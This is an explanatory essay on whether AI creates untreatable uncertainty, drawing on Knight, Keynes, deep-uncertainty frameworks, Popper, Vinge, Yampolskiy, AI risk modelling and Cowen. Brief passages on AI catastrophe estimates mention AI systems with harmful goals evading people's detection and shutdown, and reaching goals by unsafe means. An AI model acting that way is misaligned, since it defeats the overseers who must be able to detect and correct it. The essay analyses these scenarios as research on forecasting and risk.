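# Whether AI temporarily adds to the world's untreatable uncertainties

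## What makes an uncertainty untreatable

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help people answer open questions about the future by analysing data or running experiments faster than they could. It can also raise new questions and make familiar ones harder to answer. For some of the new questions, a statistician with enough records can estimate the odds of each answer, and an insurer can sell cover against a bad one. Others may be untreatable by any study, test or insurance pool available at the time. Whether AI adds to these untreatable uncertainties, and whether the increase would be temporary, depends on distinctions that economists, policy analysts and philosophers have developed over about a century.

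Most of what makes an uncertainty untreatable can be illustrated by one example, the number of people who will work as translators in some country ten years from now. Software already does part of the job. Government planners, language schools and translators must make decisions that depend on the number before they can know it.

### Risk and uncertainty

The American economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all. He reasoned that if owners knew the odds of every outcome, they could treat losses as a regular cost, and competition would eliminate profit. Champagne producers, for example, lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so breakage is an expense like labour. Fire insurance turns losses into a regular cost for owners who have too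 few buildings to do so alone, because an insurer with thousands of buildings can predict roughly how many will burn, though not which ones.

Measuring the odds of an event requires a group of similar cases. Throws of a perfect die are alike in every respect that matters, so a mathematician can calculate the odds without throwing it. Buildings differ, so an insurer has to count fires and accept a rougher figure. A manufacturer considering enlarging a factory can do neither, because the decision is nearly unique. The manufacturer still forms an estimate, and even an opinion of how good it is, but has no record of similar cases to base the estimate on. Knight proposed the word "risk" for situations with measurable odds and "uncertainty" for situations like the manufacturer's. Economists now use "Knightian uncertainty" for situations where people can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded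 probabilities for them.

The chance that a 40-year-old translator dies within ten years is a risk in this sense, because life insurers have tables for it. How many translators will be in work is closer to the factory example. One could group it with earlier cases in which machines took over skilled work, such as typesetting, and count how often employment fell. Knight anticipated this approach. He granted that one can always form a class "if the bars are let down", but doubted that anyone would stake a factory on the result. The boundary is therefore a matter of degree, and depends largely on how loose a comparison people will accept.

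In *The General Theory of Employment*, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) used examples to show what he meant by uncertainty. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. He thought no probability could be calculated for the prospect of a European war, the price of copper and the rate of interest twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, or the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. "We simply do not know," he wrote. The question about translators is similar to the one about inventions.

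Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they do so by relying on conventions. They assume that the present will last, accept current prices as a correct summary of the future, and copy one another. Conventions with so little basis can collapse without warning. A settled consensus about translators' jobs is therefore weak evidence that anyone can estimate the odds reliably.

### Deep uncertainty and its levels

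Knight and Keynes wrote mostly about missing probabilities, but policy analysts found that other things can be missing too. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines uncertainty as deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects causes with results, the probabilities that go into the model, or the value of the results. RAND, which published the book, gives the same three parts in slightly different words on its web page *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*.

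With translators, all three are in doubt. Economists could hold rival models, in which cheaper translation either replaces people or brings in so many new texts that demand for human checking grows. Even those who shared a model could differ over how fast the software will improve and how soon clients will trust it. And translators may count a smaller profession as a loss, while readers gain books that nobody would have paid to translate. Data could help with the models and the odds, but no amount of it would give a probability that a smaller profession is a bad thing.

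In *Managing deep uncertainty*, Kwakkel attributes deep uncertainty partly to the limits of prediction in complex systems, partly to differences of perspective among the people involved, and partly to constant change in the systems. The constant change is the awkward part for translators, because records of how clients used one generation of software may be of little use to planners in predicting how they will use the next.

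*Deep Uncertainty*, a 2013 encyclopedia article by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, sets out five levels of uncertainty between two extremes that serve only as limits. The right-hand column below applies the scale to translators.

| Level | What people know | The number of translators in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Complete certainty | Everything, exactly | Planners have the true figure |
| 1. A clear enough future | They are not quite sure, and do not measure the doubt | Planners extend today's figure and check that a few per cent either way would not change their plans |
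| 2. Alternate futures with probabilities | Statistics describe the doubt adequately | Planners fit a forecast, with a margin of error, to decades of steady employment data |
| 3. Alternate futures with ranking | They can order the possibilities by likelihood, without numbers | Planners describe slow, medium and fast adoption of software and call medium the likeliest |
| 4. Multiplicity of futures | They can list possibilities but cannot rank them, or cannot agree on a ranking | Experts add futures in which human translators become more numerous, and cannot agree on any order |
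| 5. Unknown future | Only that they do not know | Planners suspect that "translator" may no longer name a distinct job, and trust no list |
| Total ignorance | Nothing | The question has occurred to nobody |

Deep uncertainty covers levels 4 and 5. The boundaries between levels are conventional, and a later version of the scale has four levels instead of five. A level describes somebody's knowledge of a question at a certain time, so the same question can move between levels. A planner in a decade of stable technology might reasonably have placed translators at level 2. With software changing every year, level 4 seems more accurate. Walker and colleagues observe that new information can show a process to be more complicated than people had thought, so more knowledge does not always move a question towards certainty.

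Level 5 still describes ignorance that people recognise. Unawareness, which means not having thought of a possibility, lies beyond Level 5 and needs its own formal models. Writers often confuse the two. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on severe uncertainty, classify Keynes's examples as "unknown unknowns", the popular name for unawareness, although Keynes could name the war and the copper price and lacked only their odds.

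### A working definition

"Untreatable" is not a standard term, and the field has few standard terms. Andreoletti and colleagues list "fundamental", "radical", "deep", "great" and "genuine" as other names for severe uncertainty, and they extend the concept to doubts about ethics and about the correct theory of rational choice. *Defining uncertainty*, a paper that tries to merge the existing schemes, reports that there is no shared terminology or full agreement on a typology in the regulatory and management sciences.

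One workable definition is that an uncertainty is untreatable if the methods available at the time, such as study, testing or pooling of losses, cannot turn it into usable probabilities before a decision is due.

A trial that kept translation software out of half a country for ten years would be very informative, but nobody will run it, so it does not count as feasible. Pooling fails if one software release can cut the work of all translators in the same year, because an insurer who covers ten thousand of them could face nearly all the claims at once. The deadline matters because a language school that sets its intake this spring cannot use next year's survey.

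Untreatability depends on whether a remedy is within reach, so it differs from deep uncertainty, which describes what people lack now. Planners who disagree about the right model for translators' jobs are in deep uncertainty, but their uncertainty is treatable if a six-month study would settle the matter.

An uncertainty can be untreatable at one time and treatable later, so finding a treatment doesn't show that it was treatable all along. Similarly, a doctor who called a bacterial infection incurable in 1900 could be right about that patient and wrong about patients fifty years later. The chance of a house fire became a risk in Knight's sense only after somebody had counted fires. The number of translators in 2036 may be untreatable for a school that must decide in 2026 but treatable for one that decides in 2033, with seven more years of employment records and perhaps better ways to analyze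 them.

Some uncertainties end without anyone treating them, because the date they concern arrives. Keynes's question about wealth-owners in 1970 now has an answer, but no one who had to decide in 1937 ever got usable odds on it. An increase in untreatable uncertainties is therefore temporary if their total number rises and later falls back to about its earlier level, because old ones lapse or become treatable faster than new ones appear.

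### Created, revealed and moved

AI can also be connected with an uncertainty that it did not create. A created uncertainty is one that would not exist without AI, such as whether courts will enforce a contract that software translated and no person checked.

Suppose instead that an AI program works through tax records and finds that the official count of translators misses most freelancers. Planners now trust their figures less, but the figures were just as bad before AI revealed the problem. Or suppose that an agency dismisses its salaried translators and hires freelancers by the job. This shifts the uncertainty about a slack year from the agency to the freelancers, and the total may be unchanged. Knight counted such transfers, to people more willing or better placed to bear uncertainty, among the main ways an economy deals with it.

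The headline example is harder to sort. Employment in an occupation ten years ahead was never certain. Migration, trade and public spending would affect it even without AI, so AI adds to an existing uncertainty. One person could list "translators' jobs" as a single uncertainty that AI has enlarged. Another could list software quality, clients' trust, copyright law and wages as four uncertainties, most of them new. A third could list these separately for every pair of languages and get hundreds. No one division is uniquely correct, so a count that rises from ten to forty may reflect a more detailed list and no change in anyone's situation. Counts from different years are comparable only if the division stays fixed. Even then, an item about one language pair counts as much as an item about the whole profession unless somebody assigns weights.

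### Treating and coping

People can often act sensibly without reducing the uncertainty they face. Lempert and colleagues proposed that planners stop asking what the long-term future will bring and ask which actions today would be consistent with their long-term interests. The method that grew from this is called robust decision-making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to what RAND calls "predict-then-act", in which analysts use models and data to describe a best-estimate future. In robust decision-making, analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions to find the ones in which it fails. Then they search for changes that make the plan perform acceptably across most of the range, even if it isn't the best plan in any single case.

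David Groves and Robert Lempert applied the method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in southern California. In 2005 the agency had finished a 25-year supply plan that left out climate change. They varied six parameters over several hundred runs. The plan failed, meaning its costs ran at least 20% above the baseline, when three things coincided: rainfall dropped by 8% or more, the share of rain that reached the groundwater fell by more than 4%, and the agency missed its goals for recycling waste water. The managers and local officials did not agree on how likely climate effects were, but they could still agree on cheap early improvements and on indicators that would trigger further steps.

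This work produced no probability of drought. The agency coped, but the uncertainty remained untreated. Flexible plans also leave uncertainty untreated. Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel (2013), in *Adapt or Perish*, advise planners to commit to short-term actions, keep their options open and watch for signs that the plan needs changing. A language school could follow that advice by reviewing its intake each year and teaching skills that are useful outside translation. Its graduates might do well whatever happens to the demand for translators, but their success would not be evidence that anyone had learned to predict that demand.

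### Whether a probability is always available

Many people who think about forecasting believe that any uncertainty can be given a probability. Gregory Lewis defends this view in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, a reply to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Andreas Mogensen. They had asked how anyone can compare charities whose effects reach into the distant future, and explored the idea that a person so deeply uncertain should hold a set of probability functions instead of one. Lewis answers that the person can always give a single best guess and say how fragile it is. A guess is resilient if further thought would not be expected to shift it, like 50% for a coin known to be fair, and fragile if an hour or a decade of work would probably shift it. On this view, a person can give a probability that the number of translators will halve, and its fragility is a reason to investigate.

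Part of Lewis's argument is that sets of probabilities cause problems for learning and choice. If a person starts with every value between 0 and 1 as a possible chance of heads for a coin of unknown bias, that range never narrows, however often the coin lands heads. The person never learns from the flips because, for each value in the range, some member of the original set would have reached it after updating on them. Choice is also harder because, under a common decision rule, one action counts as better than another only if it is better under every probability in the set.

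He also appeals to results. In December 2017 a public forecasting site asked whether another member state besides the United Kingdom would schedule a referendum on leaving the European Union or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis knew almost nothing about the politics of the 27 countries and answered 10%. None of them scheduled one, and his Brier score was 0.02. (The score adds up squared errors, so 0 is perfect and a constant answer of 50% scores 0.5.) His average across all his questions was about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. People who knew little still did better than chance by giving numerical probabilities.

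This is good evidence about questions that resolve within a year or two. Lewis concedes that no one can score forecasts of the very long run, but argues that the difference is one of degree, since forecasters on political questions also have to extrapolate well beyond the available base rates. Lewis may be right, but forecasting a fast-changing trade in 2036 requires much more extrapolation, and the scores do not cover forecasts that far ahead. Beating chance is also a low standard. It may be enough for choosing between two charities, but an insurer who set premiums by it would soon be in financial trouble.

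Marco Grossi argues in *What are the odds?* (2025) that some numbers are too arbitrary to use at all. The paper examines an estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. The estimate assumes that catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail: technical barriers to extremely powerful AI, a social ban on the research, harmless goals in the AI systems, and people's ability to detect and disable dangerous systems. Someone with no further information might give each safeguard a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed. Multiplying these chances gives 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

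The list may be incomplete, so the person adds a fifth item for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. At 50% again, the answer halves to 3.125%. If the fifth item contains four separate possibilities, the same rule gives 0.5⁸, about 0.39%. The figure can also rise. Some methods of detecting dangerous AI rely on other, well-behaved AI, which would be unavailable if the effort to give AI harmless goals had failed. Allowing for that cuts the chance that detection works from 50% to 25% and raises the four-item total to 9.375%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for a specific number or even a range, because no one can calibrate an item made up of possibilities nobody has imagined.

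The argument relies on the rule that possibilities we are equally ignorant about should get equal probabilities, which Grossi admits is controversial. Lewis could reply that a thoughtful forecaster has reasons for preferring some numbers to others and need not start from 50%. He could add that a figure that swings from 9% to 0.4% is still a probability, though a very fragile one. That reply seems right about the word "probability", but the practical difficulty remains. Some of Grossi's swings come from dividing up the possibilities differently, and other people have little reason to adopt a number that depends on how its author happened to divide them.

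Knight had already granted much of what Lewis wants. He held that a person making an isolated decision acts on an estimate in the same way whether or not statistics support it. The statistics make a difference when others have to rely on the estimate, as they do when they pool losses. So the dispute is less about whether a number exists than about whether it is "usable", as the definition of treatable requires, and that depends on the decision. A student choosing between two degrees may need to know only that translators' jobs are more likely to shrink than to grow. A company selling ten-year income insurance to translators needs the odds to within a few percentage points, which a fragile guess can't provide.

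## Arguments that AI creates new uncertainties

For decades, writers have argued that intelligent machines would make the future harder to foresee. Some expect the machines to speed up discoveries that nobody can anticipate, or to become more intelligent than the people trying to predict them. Others stress that the makers of AI systems don't fully understand how they work, or that many of these systems will interact with one another, and with firms and governments, in ways that can't be seen by studying any one of them alone. Even if all of this is true, people could still have usable probabilities for many decisions.

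### Discoveries nobody can anticipate

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the basic argument in his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which a theorist can work out its next stages. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his outline, which begins with three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
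2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the second step convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Anyone who could have fully described a future discovery in 1957 would have made it then. He accepted that this was not a proof, but said he had developed one, which he published in 1982. He concluded that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. AI forecasters would therefore face the same limit.

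The argument applies to all of history, and AI affects it only if AI speeds up discovery. If scientists with AI make thirty years' worth of discoveries in ten, a planner who asks in 2026 about translators in 2036 faces as many unknown discoveries as a planner without AI would face when asking about 2056. Mortgages, degrees and power stations last as long as before, so more of their lifetime falls in the period that depends on unknown discoveries. On this account, AI mainly brings forward uncertainties that people would have faced later.

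Popper's reasoning applies to the content of a discovery, not to a statement such as "chemists will patent more battery designs next year than this year", which someone can have good grounds for believing without knowing any of the designs. Similarly, Knight's fire insurers can estimate how many buildings will burn without knowing which ones. Popper wrote that his argument still allows economists, for example, to test their theories by predicting what will happen under certain conditions. He said it rules out predictions of historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them.

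The content of a discovery can sometimes be predicted. Dmitri Mendeleev used the gaps in his periodic table to predict the properties of undiscovered elements. The timing of a discovery can be harder to foresee. On the morning of 19 September 1994, the mathematician Andrew Wiles was close to giving up on repairing his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when he suddenly saw how to complete it. No one knew the problem better, yet his expectations were badly wrong. Forecasters can reduce such errors by predicting the total number of solutions across hundreds of problems, since some will come sooner than expected and others later.

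Forecasts of rates and broad effects therefore remain possible under Popper's logic, but they can fail for other reasons. A rate is reliable only while the process behind it stays roughly the same, and the premise here is that AI changes that process. Averages also help little when one discovery outweighs the rest. In 1935, even excellent figures on the growth of physics would have been almost useless for predicting the weapons of 1945, because so much depended on whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible.

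### Agents more intelligent than their observers

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented his essay *Technological Singularity* (also circulated as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*) at a NASA symposium in 1993. He wrote that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the effect of approaching superhuman intelligence, as "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to the unknowable. Vinge supported this with an analogy from evolution. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can imagine what would happen, while natural selection has to try solutions out in the world. He thought that machines able to simulate outcomes much faster still would begin a period as different from the human past as humans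 are from the lower animals.

Vinge's argument has three premises: people will build agents more intelligent than themselves, those agents will determine much of what happens, and less intelligent observers cannot foresee what more intelligent agents will do. If all three hold, prediction fails once such agents exist. Vinge was less strict about this than his image of a wall suggests. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, an online exchange from 1998, he claims only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He still welcomes speculation and considers some scenarios more likely than others. Ranking scenarios by likelihood without assigning probabilities is level 3 on the uncertainty scale of Walker and colleagues, well short of total ignorance.

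In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy offers a proof of the premise about observers. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict precisely and consistently which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its ultimate goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, he argues, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

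The weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. A poor chess player with an exact copy of a chess program can run it in advance and see its moves. Yampolskiy could answthat the copy is doing the predicting. That seems fair, but it also means that a test can sometimes make up for the observer's lack of intelligence. Even if every step were sound, the proof would establish little, because a single wrong prediction is enough for an observer to fail to predict "precisely and consistently". The proof gives no minimum for how often observers will be wrong or how much their mistakes will matter. Yampolskiy himself says that statistical prediction can still do better than chance.

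He also cites results from theoretical computer science. Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, though it may still be possible to settle the question for one program. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that some programs are so complex that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. But Yampolskiy also reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some irreducible processes become predictable at a coarser level of description. They reproduced the large-scale behaviour of cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules, without following the small-scale details.

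The developers of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did not know which move it would make each turn, but they knew it would try to win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point about the chess program Stockfish 17. People can easily predict that it will beat them, but they cannot predict its moves, because that would require playing chess at least as well as it does. As such a system becomes smarter, its moves become harder to predict but its success becomes easier to predict.

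The confidence about the winner comes from a long record of games. On the Elo scale, the usual rating system in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91% of the points. The result of a match is therefore a risk in Knight's sense. The rules of chess also stay the same, and everyone knows the program's goal. Outside chess, as Yampolskiy notes, people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". People learn little from the prediction that a capable agent will reach a goal nobody can state clearly.

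The side effects of how an AI system reaches its goal also matter. Yampolskiy points out that most ways to reach a desirable state of the world are undesirable and unsafe, whereas a loss at chess is the same whichever moves the program chose. If a translation agency tells an AI system to halve its costs, the owner may be able to confidently predict that costs will fall, but the agency's translators need to know how the system will do it.

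The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that Vinge's wall would block prediction. In a comment that Yampolskiy quotes, he predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought economic theory would let forecasters predict some of the behaviour of competing agents. He also thought people might influence the values of the agents they create, and that those agents would have the technology to make the world fit their values. A forecaster could then list the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, and expect the world to settle into one of the corresponding states.

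The prediction about space does little to help anyone plan a pension. The prediction about values would be more useful, but it depends on who will be influential and whether they can give AI the values they intend. A forecaster who has no probabilities for either faces Knightian uncertainty again.

In an earlier mailing-list message, *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) discussed the definition of a "singularity" as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. He observed that such a point is relative to an observer at a particular moment. It would never arrive for someone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction, however fast everything else was changing. Untreatable uncertainty similarly depends on the observer and the moment.

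### Systems without a blueprint

Engineers who estimate accident risks at a nuclear power station know what each part is for, so they can draw a fault tree, which starts from an accident such as loss of cooling and traces it back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If cooling stops only when a main pump and a backup pump both fail, and each fails independently once in 1,000 demands, the tree gives one loss of cooling per million demands.

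*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to estimate the odds that an advanced AI model will fail badly. Developers "grow" a model more than they design it, using optimisation procedures that fit a vast number of variables to data instead of assembling parts with known functions. They have no complete blueprint for predicting what the model will do, and attempts to explain trained models from the outside have had limited results. Records of past accidents are also scarce. If sound estimates require either knowledge of a system's parts or a long record of its failures, and developers have neither, then nobody can give well-founded odds of a bad failure.

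However, people can collect statistics on things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone explained how it worked, and they learned its side effects from patients. Developers can likewise give a model thousands of ordinary tasks and count its errors.

Rare failures take many more tests to rule out than common ones. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that a disastrous error happens less than once in a million uses, a developer therefore needs about three million clean trials that resemble real use. Touzet and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can establish with certainty how a system will behave in other environments or interact with users and other AI systems. The results of earlier trials may also not apply to a new model.

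Touzet and colleagues still think people should try to estimate the risks. Where data are missing, they recommend structured questioning of experts, for example by the Delphi method, in which experts typically revise their estimates over several anonymous rounds. Analysts can then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and records how often harm results. They can revise the estimates as test results come in. The simulation shows what the experts' opinions imply but adds no facts about the AI model. Its output may look like an insurer's table even though it is based on guesses that another month of work would change. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn against giving numbers too much weight just because they look precise.

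They also call for research into AI that developers could prove safe. AI is opaque because of the way companies build it now, and that may change.

Another warning concerns programs that detect phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. A simple risk model treats each attack as an independent event with the same chance of success. Real attackers learn from their failures, so the model underestimates the chance that an attack eventually gets through.

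### Systems that respond to one another

The attackers adapt to the program, and its owners will presumably adapt to the attackers. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) describes the same pattern on a much larger scale and calls it structural risk. The term covers the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider social and technical system, including chains of reactions, incentives and imbalances of power.

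Kilian distinguishes three overlapping categories of structural risk. Some risks begin with existing social conditions, as when competition pushes a company to release a model before testing it thoroughly. Others begin with the technology. If AI helped one state locate another's hidden nuclear weapons, or if the other state merely suspected that it could, deterrence might break down. The third category is feedback loops. Companies hurry to stay ahead of competitors, and governments invest because they distrust their rivals, which gives the rivals a reason to invest too. Kilian says American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China led to a black market in chips and sped up China's own production.

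This argument has three premises: AI systems, firms and states respond to one another; their responses produce effects that nobody would find by studying any of them alone; and the combination cannot be tested anywhere but in the real world. So even someone who understood each part perfectly could not work out the odds for the whole.

Forecasts can cause reactions too. If a respected institute predicts that half of all translators will lose their jobs, fewer students will train, and the resulting shortage may raise wages for those who remain. A government that reads about a rival's coming military AI system may start a programme of its own, which makes the rival hurry. In simple cases, some forecast would still be right after everyone had reacted to it, but a forecaster can find it only by knowing how people will react.

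*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) describes how overlooking an option for one factor can leave out many combinations when factors interact. Suppose an analyst considers four countries, each with three possible AI policies, and lists 3⁴ = 81 combinations. If every country also has one option the analyst has not thought of, there are 4⁴ = 256 combinations, and the list covers less than a third of them. The analyst cannot correct for this by scaling down every estimate by a fixed amount, because the missing combinations may together be much more or less probable than their number suggests.

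Little of this is unique to AI. Kilian grants that all general-purpose technologies have cascading indirect effects, and traces a path from coal and railways to the armies of the Second World War. Governments considered unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable until Germany adopted it in the First World War. AI may increase the number of parties that respond and shorten the time between responses, but we cannot tell from the argument alone how much more uncertainty that creates.

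Some systems can be predicted even though their parts interact. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review by Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), discusses "phantom" traffic jams, which form without any accident or roadworks and which researchers can now explain as waves of stopping and starting. In many systems of this kind, analysts can find statistical laws for how the whole system responds to disturbances, but they cannot predict the size of any one response. In others, small errors grow over time, so only short-term forecasts work.

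Xu and colleagues suggest estimating how far ahead forecasts remain accurate enough to use. If farmers need weather forecasts that are right 80% of the time, and forecasters can manage that only ten days ahead, forecasts for a month ahead are not worth paying for. Weather services can find such limits because they make forecasts every day and soon learn whether they were right. A race between great powers to build advanced AI may happen only once, in which case forecasters could not find the limit this way.

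### Whether AI societies are easier to predict

Groups of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, might be more predictable than groups of people. Kilian describes AI systems as deterministic and predictable if their inputs stay fairly constant, unlike people, whose emotions and preferences shift. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) gives a fuller argument about agents built on large language models (LLMs). Social scientists usually have to infer from records how people influence one another, and people may behave differently in a laboratory. With an AI agent, a researcher can repeat the same situation hundreds of times and vary only one detail. Given the same prompt, the agent behaves in a group as it did in the test.

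Some experiments support this. Baumann and Starnini used measurements of single agents to predict how posts would spread through simulated networks, and El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, forecast changes of opinion in simulated communities with a compact statistical model. But Baumann and Starnini's predictions failed when they ignored how many contacts each agent had. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, adds that a model can improve at predicting individual agents without improving at predicting the group's average opinion.

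The researchers also knew the whole network, wrote the agents' instructions and gave the agents little or no memory. Agents that trade or negotiate for different owners may have private instructions and remember past dealings, and a developer can replace the underlying model at any time. An organisation that runs all the agents in a group can test them in ways that no government could test its citizens, but that advantage shrinks once other people and their agents join the group.

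### Cowen's case for radical agnosticism

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen argues that nearly all living Americans have known only a period without truly radical technological change, and that AI is about to end that period. He says that nobody at the beginning of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. In his view, people can imperfectly predict the short-term effects of such technologies, but nobody is good at predicting the medium or long term. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that any specific scenario, including one in which AI destroys humanity, is fairly unlikely.

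Cowen also gives a reason to distrust pessimistic forecasts in particular. It is easier to describe destruction than to see how a transformed society would hold together, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate will become more pessimistic the longer they continue.

His premise about history is plausible, but he supports it with three examples (printing, fossil fuels and fire) and doesn't count what people at the time predicted. In Daily Nous's *Thinking about Life with AI*, the philosopher Justin Weinberg remarks that saying AI will be as unpredictable in its effects as fire or the printing press is itself a bold prediction. He suggests that technical changes may be easier to foresee than social ones. His example is a 1950 *Popular Mechanics* article about the year 2000, which anticipated, in some form, video calls and fabrics that are easier to clean, but still described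 the cleaning as the work of "the housewife of 2000". A reader replied that the article had actually predicted furniture she could wash with a hose, and plastic dishes that would melt in hot water and go down the drain, and Weinberg conceded that he might have been too charitable.

The blogger Scott Alexander objects to how Cowen uses uncertainty. His reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, criticizes the mistake of inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen", which he calls the "safe uncertainty fallacy". He writes that when people have no idea when something will happen, the answer sometimes turns out to be "soon".

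Cowen has a separate argument for going ahead with AI. He thinks the old stability is ending with or without it, so a halt would also lead into the unknown, with fewer benefits. But he also calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility and expects the good from AI to considerably outweigh the bad. Agnosticism about the odds supports neither claim. Any scenario looks unlikely if it is described in enough detail, but the chances of different scenarios add up. Fifty mutually exclusive chains of events leading to catastrophe, each with a 0.5% chance, would make the total risk 25%.

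### Which uncertainties are untreatable

If the test is whether people can get usable odds in time for a decision, the intelligence of AI systems mostly makes forecasting hard rather than impossible. Observers who know an agent's goal and have a record of its ability can often predict the result without predicting each move, and those who have a copy of the system can run it first. Yampolskiy's conclusion is more serious when a system is opaque, because makers who cannot check an agent's goal may be wrong about the result too.

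Developers can count an opaque model's errors in everyday use, so uncertainty about those errors is treatable. Estimating the chance of a rare disaster would take millions of realistic trials, which makes that uncertainty untreatable for a developer who must decide within months whether to release a new model. AI creates this uncertainty in the strict sense, because without AI there would be no model to fail. Better ways of inspecting models, or proofs that they are safe, could make it treatable later.

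Whether discoveries create untreatable uncertainty depends on who is deciding. A company that plans to make one type of battery for thirty years can be ruined by chemistry that nobody has thought of yet, and no study can estimate the odds of that. But an investor who spreads money across a hundred laboratories needs only a rough estimate of how often laboratories succeed, which is a difficult but ordinary forecast.

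The strongest case for untreatable uncertainty comes from interaction among firms and states. There is no record of cases similar to a race between governments, and pooling risk fails if thousands of firms rely on the same model and suffer the same fault on the same day. Closed groups of AI agents are an exception because their owners can test them. Some of this uncertainty would also exist without AI, since states have always surprised one another. Cowen's agnosticism is most defensible for decisions that depend on how whole societies will respond over a decade or more. He grants that people can predict the short term, and many business decisions depend only on that.

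## Ways to describe and count new uncertainties

Even if AI creates untreatable uncertainties, people need a way to count them to tell whether their number is rising. A list is not enough, because people can't list uncertainties that have never occurred to them, and they can divide up the rest in many ways. Researchers in several fields have developed tools for parts of the problem, which let people measure how far the best available forecasts fall short, keep track of dangers as they think of them, adjust old probabilities when a new possibility turns up, or estimate how often something unprecedented will happen.

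### Unpredictability relative to a predictor

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines an AI system's unpredictability relative to the people and programs making the predictions, because some things look unpredictable only until someone finds a pattern. Engineers often describe predictability as a property of the system itself. The paper deals mostly with predicting "validity", meaning how good a result will be by a measure such as correctness or safety. For example, passengers in a self-driving car want to know whether they will arrive safely, but seldom need to predict each turn of the wheel.

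In slightly simplified notation, unpredictability is

Q = min over p̂ ∈ F(b) of E[ S( p̂(V(t+h) | H(t)), v ) ]

Here t is the present and h is the horizon, so V(t+h) is the validity of a result that lies h ahead. H(t) is the history so far, including the tasks, the AI systems, their users and earlier results. F(b) is a family of predictors, such as all the formulas of one type that someone can fit with a budget b of data, computing power or time. Each predictor p̂ uses the history to give a probability to every possible result. S scores that forecast against v, the result that occurs, and a lower score is better. E averages the scores over the histories and results that arise in practice, and "min" takes the lowest average. Q is therefore the error that remains when people use the best predictor within budget b.

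A hypothetical self-driving car shows how a richer predictor can remove uncertainty. Its trips are split equally among straight roads in clear air, straight roads in fog, winding roads in clear air, and winding roads in fog. The car always fails on winding roads in fog and never fails otherwise. S is the Brier score, here counting only the squared error in the predicted probability of success, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25 instead of 0.5.

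A predictor that knows nothing about a trip does best by always forecasting 75%, and its average score, Q, is 0.1875. One that knows whether the road winds can forecast 100% for straight roads and 50% for winding ones, which lowers Q to 0.125. A predictor that also knows about the fog makes no errors, so Q falls to 0 even though the car is the same.

The gains are usually smaller with real systems. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a competition in which AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated arena. Using the overall success rate as the forecast for every agent gave a Brier score of 0.248. Using each agent's own success rate lowered the score to 0.176, and a model that also used three task features lowered it to 0.154. Including every available feature lowered it only slightly further, to 0.148.

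Good predictions can make an unreliable system useful, because people can avoid the cases where it will fail. In another of the paper's examples, researchers used four versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, to tidy up data, then trained a small predictor on the results. Rejecting every task with a predicted chance of success below 1% avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers.

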